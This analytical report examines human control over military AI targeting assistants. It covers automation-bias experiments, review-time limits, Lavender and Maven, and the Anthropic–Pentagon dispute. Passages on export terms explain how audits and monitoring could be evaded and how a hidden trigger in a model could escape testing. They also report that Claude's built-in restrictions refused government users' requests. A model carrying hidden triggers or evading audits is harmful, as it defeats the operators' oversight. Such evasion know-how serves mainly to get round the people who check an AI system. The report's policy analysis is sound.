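In the river case, the commander turned down the assistant's top-ranked target because a drone could reach the village within an hour and the staff could wait up to a day. If a thousand other nominations had been in the queue, the target officer would probably never have opened the file. The commander would still have had the authority to refuse, but no reason to use it. Such a situation requires meaningful human control, which means control by people with the time, information, skill and authority to judge a recommendation and reject it.

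### From the weapons debate to the headquarters

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The British campaign group Article 36 put it forward in 2013, and it was soon taken up by diplomats, who were mostly concerned with the moment when a weapon fires. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes the usual scheme. A person "in the loop" authorises each attack, a person "on the loop" supervises and may have a short time to veto one, and a system "off the loop" attacks without human authorisation or supervision.

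The staff in the river case are in the loop, so the assistant would pass this test. Bode warns that such a person can be "ornamental rather than meaningful", because the test ignores what people need in order to judge and how working with a machine changes their judgement. The test also draws attention away from earlier choices, such as which data the model reads.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They began with a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons, and derived two conditions from it, "tracking" and "tracing". Tracking requires the whole system, people and software together, to respond to the moral reasons of those who design and use it and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires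 that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

In the river case, the commander's reason for sparing the clinic was the crowd outside it. The staff responded to that fact even though the ranking did not, so the system as a whole met the tracking condition. It would have failed the tracing condition if everyone who signed the order had believed that "confirmed by three sources" meant that three sources had confirmed it, because none of them would have understood how the assistant arrived at its claim.

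On this account, human approval is not enough for control. Engineers can add to control through good design, for example by making the assistant display nearby clinics, which helps staff act on their own reasons. But a licensing officer cannot measure how well a headquarters responds to moral reasons. Lushenko (2026) notes in *AI, trust, and the war room* that people often use "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement" interchangeably, and that it is unclear how to measure either. The officer therefore needs simpler conditions to check, even though a headquarters could meet them all and still make bad decisions.

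### Five conditions an official can check

According to a list by the scholar Schwarz, which Lushenko quotes, users need adequate information about the target, the system and the context. They also need training, a system that has passed its tests, and enough time to intervene. Drinkall sets a similar standard for planning, where staff need enough time and awareness of the model's limits to compare its courses of action critically. Neither standard covers what happens to a person who objects, so the table adds a condition for this. It matters because military organisations are built on obedience.

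| Condition | What the officer can ask to see |
|---|---|
| Time | Review times from an exercise at the pace the recipient expects in war |
| Independent sources | Staff opening the reports and images behind a nomination, not just the assistant's summary |
| Training | Each analyst's results on files that contain planted errors |
| Authority to refuse | A standing order that names who can stop a nomination and who can overrule them |
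| No penalty for refusing | Equal paperwork for both answers, no quota of approvals, and the later postings of officers who refused |

Paperwork can sway an analyst's decision, and its effect is easy to overlook. If an analyst can approve a truck as a target with one click but has to write to a colonel to reject it, a tired analyst will tend to approve. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that such incentives have badly weakened human oversight in the United States and Israel, where people formally hold a veto over every target. They rely heavily on press reports and commentary, so their account of particular strikes is uncertain. But an official can check a recipient's standing orders for the same incentives before any sale.

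### How people use a machine's advice

Automation bias can lead staff to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a danger because the software gave no warning. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested the first error on 236 US Army cadets at West Point. In May 2025 the cadets looked at aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

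On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The cadets' education may have helped, but the experiment cannot show which part of it did.

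The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This is weaker evidence of distrust than it seems, because the measure counts everyone who kept their first answer. Judging by the number of trials, that appears to include people who were already right.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when researchers told them that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. A recipient should therefore tell its analysts which of the assistant's functions the supplier has tested and under what conditions. If the recipient describes an untested function as proven, careful staff may trust that function more than they should.

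A larger experiment found the opposite of automation bias. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes how Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested whether Israeli personnel would defer to a targeting tool. They showed 2,015 people a replica of a real targeting tool, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the tool, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference.

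This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers automatically defer to software, but Shereshevsky stresses that it comes from a single study with clear limitations. The study also concerns willingness to approve, and a person who distrusts a tool in general can still miss a particular error. The participants were not in the middle of a war, with hundreds of other targets waiting.

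### When explanations make errors more convincing

The best evidence on language models comes from doctors, who, like military staff, make serious decisions from incomplete files. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice on three patients contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, against 84.9 percent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

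Both groups had access to the model, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have done better without it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 dermatology doctors answered each question alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The model helped doctors correct 110 wrong answers but also led them to abandon 23 right ones.

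When doctors were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These are small numbers, but the gap is very large. The assistant's nomination of the trucks beside the clinic would have been persuasive in the same way, because it cited real reports, even though they did not prove what it claimed.

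The Israeli experiment and the study by Chanda and colleagues both suggest that people trust a model more when it shows its evidence. That added trust is useful only when the evidence supports the answer. The recipient should therefore judge an explanation feature by how many planted errors staff catch when using it, rather than by surveying their confidence, which a misleading feature could also raise.

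Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them were shown the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The assistant could show a similar light, but it would turn green for a wrong target if all the models made the same mistake.

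A more accurate model can also make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. If an update cut the assistant's wrong nominations from 20 to 10 in every 1,000, but the share that staff caught fell from 80 to 50 percent, five wrong nominations would get through instead of four.

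### Anchoring and loss of skill

In the experiments with cadets and dermatologists, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. Headquarters staff often see the machine's answer first, which exposes them to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they see even after considering other evidence.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, show that starting a task with a language model can help or hurt, depending on how much time people have. They gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay giving a reasoned decision. People who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but worse ones when they had 30. The extra 20 minutes barely helped those who started with the model, and they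 also remembered less of the documents.

The experiment suggests that extra review time may be wasted if staff spend it looking at the assistant's conclusion, although it involved writing essays rather than choosing targets and did not measure anchoring directly. For planned targets, an officer could read the original reports and write down a provisional view before opening the assistant's ranking. If a target will move in 15 minutes, it may be better to use the assistant from the start.

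Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* cites research from the Wharton business school on "cognitive surrender", in which people follow a model even when they know it is wrong. It also quotes the French admiral Pierre Vandier, who oversees NATO's modernisation, on the need for staff who can still criticise what AI gives them. The article does not measure soldiers' skills, so how fast they decline is unknown. The recipient would need its analysts' skills whenever the servers failed. It can track them by having the analysts work through a set of old files without the assistant every few months and comparing the results with their first attempt.

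Frequent model changes also make training harder. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Pentagon policy now requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. They argue that staff who do not know how a model fails will either trust it too much or learn to work around it. A small headquarters would do better to keep one model until its analysts know the model's weaknesses.

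### The dispute over checks in Gaza

The best-known evidence on rushed approval comes from Israel's use of Lavender, a tool that marks people as suspected members of armed groups. In 2024, anonymous intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 that they had spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. Shoker and Dorsey repeat the report and say the list had 37,000 people on it. Twelve analysts would need about 17 hours to review that many names at 20 seconds each, and about 308 hours at six minutes each.

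The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. An article in the law journal *JUSTICE* says the army's general principle is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. A later NZ Herald article describes a formal process in which an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank.

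These accounts could both be true, because a force can require independent examination while some of its units ignore the requirement. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Only records of how long officers spent on each file could settle whether the checks were that short.

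Their explanation is not entirely reassuring. According to the NZ Herald, Lavender gives each person a percentage score. If commanders decide in advance what score is high enough, they make the most important judgement once for thousands of people. An officer can still correct that judgement later, but only by checking for facts the score leaves out, such as whether a phone has changed hands.

The pace of targeting may also have influenced whom the army attacked. According to RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, the army apparently judged Lavender to be faster and more accurate than people. Foot soldiers were the easiest targets to find quickly, and they came to dominate the lists ahead of more important commanders. Checking targets individually would not have revealed this pattern.

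### Target numbers in the war with Iran

The United States has given more figures for its 2026 campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February. On 11 March, Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets (WDEF, *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says*). Other figures come from journalists or a book, and they do not all measure the same thing.

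| Figure | Where it comes from | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5,500 targets hit by 11 March | Official statement by Cooper | About 460 |
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | Pentagon data, cited by Kane and Chaudhry | About 340 |
| About 1,000 targets generated and ranked in the first 24 hours | The Washington Post, cited by Kane and Chaudhry | Not an average |
| 5,000 targets in a single day | Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, cited by Kane and Chaudhry | Not an average |

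A listed target may not have been struck yet, and one target may need several strikes. The book's figure is more than ten times the official daily average, so it probably describes how many targets the system can process. The official numbers show that American staff approved hundreds of targets a day for weeks. The four figures are evidence of the pace of work, but they are not evidence of careless review because they do not include how many people checked the targets or how long they took.

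Cooper also said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He said advanced AI tools had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but he did not name the tools, according to DefenseScoop. Press reports describe Central Command using Claude inside Maven to generate and rank targets.

Anthropic seems to have known little about this use. One of its officials told Defense One that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists and could not see how the military was using it. The company learned only afterwards that staff had used its tools to plan a raid into Venezuela in January. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that chief executive Dario Amodei did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike. The supplier in the example sale would know even less, because the assistant runs on the recipient's servers.

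*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes former officials who think that the systems largely worked as designed and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, says leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, but they describe a failure that better software would not fix, because a faster tool adds to the work of the people who check it.

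### Working out the time budget

An official can estimate before the sale how much time staff will have to check each nomination. In the example sale, 12 analysts work an eight-hour shift, which gives them 12 × 8 × 60, or 5,760 minutes. If the updated assistant produces 1,000 nominations during the shift, the analysts have an average of 5.76 minutes for each one. If two analysts must check each nomination separately, each has 2.88 minutes to do so.

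Even that overstates the time available, because it assumes that the analysts take no breaks, have no handover and do none of the summarising for which the recipient first bought the assistant. If they can spend three-quarters of the shift on nominations, they have 4,320 minutes between them. That allows 4.3 minutes per nomination if one person reviews it, or 2.2 minutes each if two people do. The target officer in the river case needed a few minutes just to open the sources and discover that none confirmed four bridging vehicles.

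The recipient can also do the calculation in reverse, choosing a review time first and using it to set a limit on nominations. The limit is the number of minutes available divided by the review time and by the number of people who must check.

| Review time per person | Limit per shift with one checker | Limit per shift with two checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 864 | 432 |
| 10 minutes | 432 | 216 |
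| 20 minutes | 216 | 108 |
| 30 minutes | 144 | 72 |

The review time should be based on an exercise with planted errors. Suppose staff catch half of the errors when they have 5 minutes for each file and 80 percent when they have 20, but do no better with 30. Twenty minutes would then be sensible. If two analysts check each file, a staff of 12 can review at most 108 nominations a shift. Reviewing all 1,000 with the same care would take about 112 analysts, which would cancel much of the saving in staff that makes these tools attractive.

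The slowest step limits how many nominations the whole headquarters can process. A single military lawyer who has 360 minutes of the shift for nominations and needs 10 minutes for each can review only 36. The recipient would need three lawyers to match the analysts' 108. With only one, the remaining 72 would either wait or go to the board without legal advice.

Targets also arrive unevenly. A limit of 108 nominations a shift means 13.5 an hour, so if a battle produces 60 in one hour, staff will need more than four hours to review them. A commander who sees the queue grow will be tempted to shorten the checks. The recipient should decide beforehand that nominations remain unapproved while they wait, and that only a named senior officer may move one forward.

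A limit makes the assistant's ranking more important, because staff will review the top 108 targets and ignore the rest. If the assistant ranks easily found trucks above a command post, no one may ever review the command post. Analysts should therefore also review a few nominations chosen at random from lower down the list. The recipient should count each truck separately toward the limit. Otherwise, staff could stay within it by putting ten trucks into one nomination.

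### Human mistakes, speed and checks on civilians

Supporters of faster tools can fairly reply that people make terrible mistakes without them. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The passengers would have lived if the crew had trusted the system.

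Like the results with the dermatologists, this is a strong argument for giving staff a second opinion, but it does not justify shorter checks. The Vincennes crew had a correct reading but too little calm to consider it, and analysts with two minutes for each file would be in a similar position. A machine that warns against attacks also differs from one that proposes them, because staff who follow a mistaken warning may lose a military opportunity, while staff who follow a mistaken proposal may kill civilians.

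Speed can also save lives. If enemy artillery is shelling a town, more people may die or lose their homes with every hour that staff spend on checks. The recipient therefore needs a fast procedure for such cases, with experienced officers ready to handle them. But only a few targets are that urgent. The bridging equipment was not urgent, because the division could not cross until the following night. If a headquarters treats every nomination as urgent, its officers must divide their attention between the artillery battery and hundreds of parked trucks.

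More targets can also mean more destruction, even if nobody makes a mistake. The laws of war permit an army to attack military objectives but do not require it to attack every one it finds. In the past, armies often lacked the staff to find them all. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a tool that finds 50 in a day, and argues that the tool removes a practical restraint that civilians have depended on. He and Yuval Shany suggest presuming that a strike is illegal if it relies on such a tool and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. He concedes that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. Limiting the number of targets nominated is a cruder restraint, but it does not give the defender that incentive.

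Evidence that faster targeting has protected civilians is weak. Shoker and Dorsey cite the monitoring group Airwars, which documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, but we don't know how many people would have died in a slower campaign. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), a study of early American use of targeting AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm increased and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The increase does not prove that AI was the cause, but it puts the burden of proof on those who promise that AI will reduce civilian deaths.

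The most promising use of speed is checking for civilians. The Pentagon reported a 97 percent time saving from an assistant called AskSage in an army exercise, though Shoker and Dorsey point out that a result from one exercise may not apply in another environment. The Pentagon's centre for civilian protection also built a layer of civilian information for Maven.

Even if the figure is right, it applies to only one part of the review. Suppose staff used to spend 60 minutes checking for civilians and 20 minutes on everything else. A 97 percent saving would cut the civilian check to 1.8 minutes and the whole review from 80 minutes to about 22. The recipient could use the time saved to send a drone over the village or call the clinic. Or it could review more than three times as many targets without examining each one more closely. The tool protects civilians far more reliably in the first case,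 so the officer should ask the recipient how it plans to use the time.

### Signs that control has become a formality

A headquarters that starts with good rules can still gradually lose control of its decisions as the war speeds up and staff get used to the assistant. A former senior military official told Defense One that in every conflict, pressure to find more targets grows after about two weeks. The recipient's commanders should keep checking for signs that approval has become automatic.

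Short review times are the simplest sign that staff are approving targets without seeing the evidence, as when opening the images and reports takes four minutes but half of the approvals take less than one. The average review time alone can hide this, because a few long reviews will raise it. Commanders should also check whether staff opened the original files and whether their written reasons merely repeat the assistant's text.

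A lack of refusals is harder to interpret, since a good tool should produce few bad nominations, but testing shows how many refusals to expect. If 1 percent of the assistant's nominations are wrong and staff catch 80 percent of those, they should refuse about 8 in every 1,000. The chance of no refusals in 1,000 nominations would then be 0.992^1,000, or about 1 in 3,000. A commander who sees 1,000 approvals in a row should suspect that staff have stopped checking before concluding that the assistant has stopped making mistakes.

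Refusals should also rise when the assistant's work gets worse. If tests found that the assistant makes ten times as many errors at night, but the night shift refuses no more nominations than the day shift, the night shift is probably missing errors. If one stubborn officer makes nearly all the refusals, control depends on that officer being on duty.

Planting errors is the clearest way to test whether staff still catch them. The staff should work on old files on a separate network, at the current wartime pace, because a false target in a live system might lead to a real attack. If they caught 40 of 50 planted errors before the war and now catch 20, the commander should lower the limit on nominations or switch off the ranking until they improve. The analysts could still use the assistant to summarise reports, and they would have more time to read the originals.

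## Setting conditions of sale that can be enforced after delivery

A limit of 108 nominations a shift protects civilians only while the recipient keeps to it. If the fighting went badly, its commanders could triple the number, and the supplier and the exporting state might not find out. They can write the limit into the contract or the export licence, but it will have little effect unless someone can detect a breach and respond. Their ability to do either depends largely on where the model runs.

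### Three ways to deliver a model

A supplier can keep the model on its own servers and let analysts query it over a network. It can instead install closed (unpublished) weights on the recipient's servers, as in the example sale. If the weights are openly released, the recipient can download them without dealing with the developer.

| | Remote access through the supplier | Closed weights on the recipient's servers | Openly released weights |
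|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see use? | The supplier and the recipient | The recipient, and others only if it lets them inspect | The recipient |
| Who can limit functions? | The supplier, at any time | The supplier before delivery, the recipient afterwards | The recipient |
| Who controls updates? | The supplier | The supplier offers them and the recipient installs them | The developer may publish them and the recipient chooses |
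| Who can stop the service? | The supplier or its government | The recipient, though the supplier can withhold updates and support | The recipient |

Anthropic's products show how much control a supplier gives up when a model leaves the supplier's servers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and makes users accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, keeps only some of these protections. Its monitoring software gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot intervene. The usage policy for the Pentagon is a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic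 cannot enforce technically.

The Pentagon used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, so a developer may be unable to see how its model is used even when the model runs in a cloud. An official should ask who holds the administrator's account and who can read the logs, whatever the sales documents call the service.

Restrictions trained into a model remain in the weights after delivery, but anyone who holds the weights can try to train them out. Contract terms are even weaker once a model is public. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one of Meta's Llama models into a military chatbot. Meta's terms banned military use at the time, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it had no account to close and could not recall the copy.

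A supplier of closed weights has a little more control, because it decides what else to deliver with them. If it leaves out the connection to the target database, analysts can still paste in a list of trucks, but they cannot easily rank a thousand a day. It can also make a function depend on a digital key that expires every 90 days. A recipient with good engineers might get around the key by running the weights in other software, but that would take effort and be much harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

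### Contract terms and signs of a breach

A condition of sale is useful only if an inspector could recognise a breach. "The recipient shall use the assistant responsibly" fails this test because two honest people could read the same log and disagree about whether the recipient had complied.

| Term | What it could require | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted functions | Summaries and courses of action only | Target lists in the logs, or the assistant's wording in target files |
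| Onward transfer | No copies or accounts outside the named headquarters | A login for another ministry, or a copy of the weights found elsewhere |
| Audit rights | Access to logs, accounts and servers at ten days' notice | A refused visit, or missing days in the logs |
| Notice of updates | 60 days' warning of any new model or function | A version on the server that no notice mentions |
| Suspension | No use of a function after a suspension order | New outputs dated after the order |

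Audits that rely on random samples can miss rare misuse. Suppose analysts break the ban on ranking in 2 percent of their sessions. An inspector who reads 150 sessions at random has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.98^150) of finding at least one breach. If analysts break the ban in only one session in a thousand, the chance falls to 14 percent, and the inspector would have to read about 3,000 sessions to get back to 95 percent. Inspectors would do better to search all the logs automatically for coordinates and lists of vehicles, then read the results and a random sample.

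Neither method finds sessions that nobody logged, and a recipient could run a second copy of the model on another server. Inspectors should therefore compare the logs with records that are harder to hide, such as those showing how many hours the processors ran and how much extra equipment the headquarters ordered.

The recipient will have good reasons to keep a foreign company away from its intercepted messages. One compromise is to admit security-cleared inspectors from the exporting state, who read the logs on site and take away only their findings. Another is to adopt Claude Gov's monitoring but let the inspectors see the risk scores.

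The recipient needs audit rights too. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that the US Army warned in 2025 that a communications system from Palantir and the drone maker Anduril was a "black box". The army could not tell whether unauthorised users had access to its data. A foreign headquarters has even more reason to check for hidden connections before it enters secret information into the assistant.

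Suing over a breach is slow, and courts generally cannot seize a foreign state's military property to pay a judgment. The supplier has more practical leverage if it can withhold updates and technical support or claim a deposit held by a bank. The exporting state can also make the main terms conditions of the licence, so that the supplier risks a penalty if it ignores a breach to keep its customer.

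### The limits Anthropic kept

The best-documented dispute over such terms is between Anthropic and its own government. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At first the Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security problem. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

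That autumn the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

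Two incidents added to the Pentagon's distrust. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic, at a meeting in December, told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned, in a conversation with another software vendor, the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

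On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the bans. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude. The formal designations followed in early March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

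### Two courts and where the dispute stands

Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, provisionally blocked one designation on 26 March, and an appeal reached the Ninth Circuit a week later, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026). On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a fair procedure and exceeded its powers under the statute. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

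The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. It also noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company "might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had said at the hearing in May that she saw no evidence of maliciousness (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

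Both rulings can be right about the facts, although they seem to describe different technologies. The California court found that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model or see the Pentagon's prompts, and that a deployed model does not change by itself. It traced one set of refusals, at a health agency, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version. But Anthropic does decide how to train the next version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, which should reveal an ordinary refusal but could miss a hidden trigger.

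On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree to the rehearing because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary in key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

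The Pentagon went ahead with removing Anthropic's products without waiting for the outcome. In March it had given its staff 180 days, until the start of September, to finish. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the classified work was still being moved. Even a customer with the Pentagon's money and several willing suppliers needed more than six months to replace one model.

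### Google's classified agreement

On 27 April 2026, during this dispute, Google amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI and xAI had already made similar agreements. Google's contract is secret, and most public knowledge of it comes from an anonymous source quoted by The Information, a technology news site.

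Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* relays that Google and the Pentagon apparently agreed to keep Gemini out of domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic's two concerns, but added the qualifier "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no veto over what the government does, so in practice the Pentagon decides what oversight is appropriate. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

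Google's wording records an intention and may still influence a cautious Pentagon lawyer, but it is very weak as a condition of sale. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. That was more effective because it left Google with no terms to enforce.

Staff pressure was no substitute for firm terms. Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the classified agreement, but management went ahead anyway, unlike after the Project Maven protests of 2018 (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders can rarely check the terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of military contracts with four AI companies, which The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

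### From a domestic sale to a foreign one

Both cases are sales by American companies to the American military. A foreign recipient can cancel its contract, but it cannot order other customers in the supplier's own country to stop dealing with the supplier. Some governments could not do this even to a domestic company. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, observes that the dispute could not have taken this form in Europe. The supplier in the example sale can therefore insist on limits with less fear of punishment, at least from the recipient.

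A company will find limits on a model's use harder to check when it sells to a foreign military than when it sells to the Pentagon. When the Pentagon promises to use a model lawfully, American courts, members of Congress and journalists can sometimes test the promise. In a foreign sale, "any lawful use" may refer to national law that the recipient's government can quickly rewrite. An export contract should therefore specify the rules the recipient must follow, including the main rules of international humanitarian law, even where national law allows more.

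The Anthropic dispute also suggests some practical contract terms. The contract should list exceptions beforehand, because an exception that requires a telephone call to the supplier during a battle is bad for both sides. It should also name people on each side who may ask and answer questions about use, and state that a question is neither an accusation nor a threat to stop service. The limits must bind every company in the chain. If the supplier licenses its model from a developer, a promise from the supplier alone does not bind the headquarters.

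### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft is the clearest example of a supplier enforcing its terms against a foreign military. In May 2025 the company said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's cloud and AI products to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

On 6 August the Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was collecting Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on a very large scale and storing the recordings in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Within ten days of the report, the company had opened a second review with an outside law firm.

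On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The company stopped certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry but continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. Smith said the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's own business records, including records of how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, and had not read the customer's data.

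The case shows that a company can enforce its terms abroad without a court, a government order or access to secret files, but that enforcement can be slow and partial. Journalists rather than an auditor found the breach, and Microsoft took 50 days to act on their report. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings out of the Netherlands and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could withdraw from the surveillance but probably did little to stop it.

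It could do even that only because the services ran on its own machines. The supplier in the example sale would have no storage records to examine and no subscription to disable. It would have to look for weaker signs, such as a help request about target lists or an order for more processors than 12 analysts could need.

### Whether a supplier should have this power

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Many people who dislike his methods could still accept that a supplier should not have this veto, because voters can remove a government that misuses force but not a software executive. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues more narrowly that a supplier creates dangerous uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential tool.

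Thayer's argument is strong against a supplier that interprets vague terms during a war or adds new ones. The government's lawyer in Washington spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The argument is weaker against a limit that both sides accepted before delivery. A company that sells a product only for certain purposes does not overrule the government, which can buy elsewhere. This reply would be much weaker if every capable supplier refused the same use, because together they would be setting military policy.

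Two governments have a claim to decide the limits on an exported model. The recipient's government may be elected, but the exporting government also answers to its voters for what it lets companies supply. The most important limits should therefore be set in the export licence, for which ministers are responsible. The supplier can add limits based on what it knows about the model, such as a ban on using it to rank night images until the supplier has tested it on them.

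Recipients also fear that a supplier could switch off a tool in the middle of a battle. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no such "kill switch", according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. That is reassuring for a customer with its own copy, but one that relies on remote access has no such protection, as the export order of June 2026 showed. Such a customer depends on the supplier, the supplier's government and a network that an enemy may cut.

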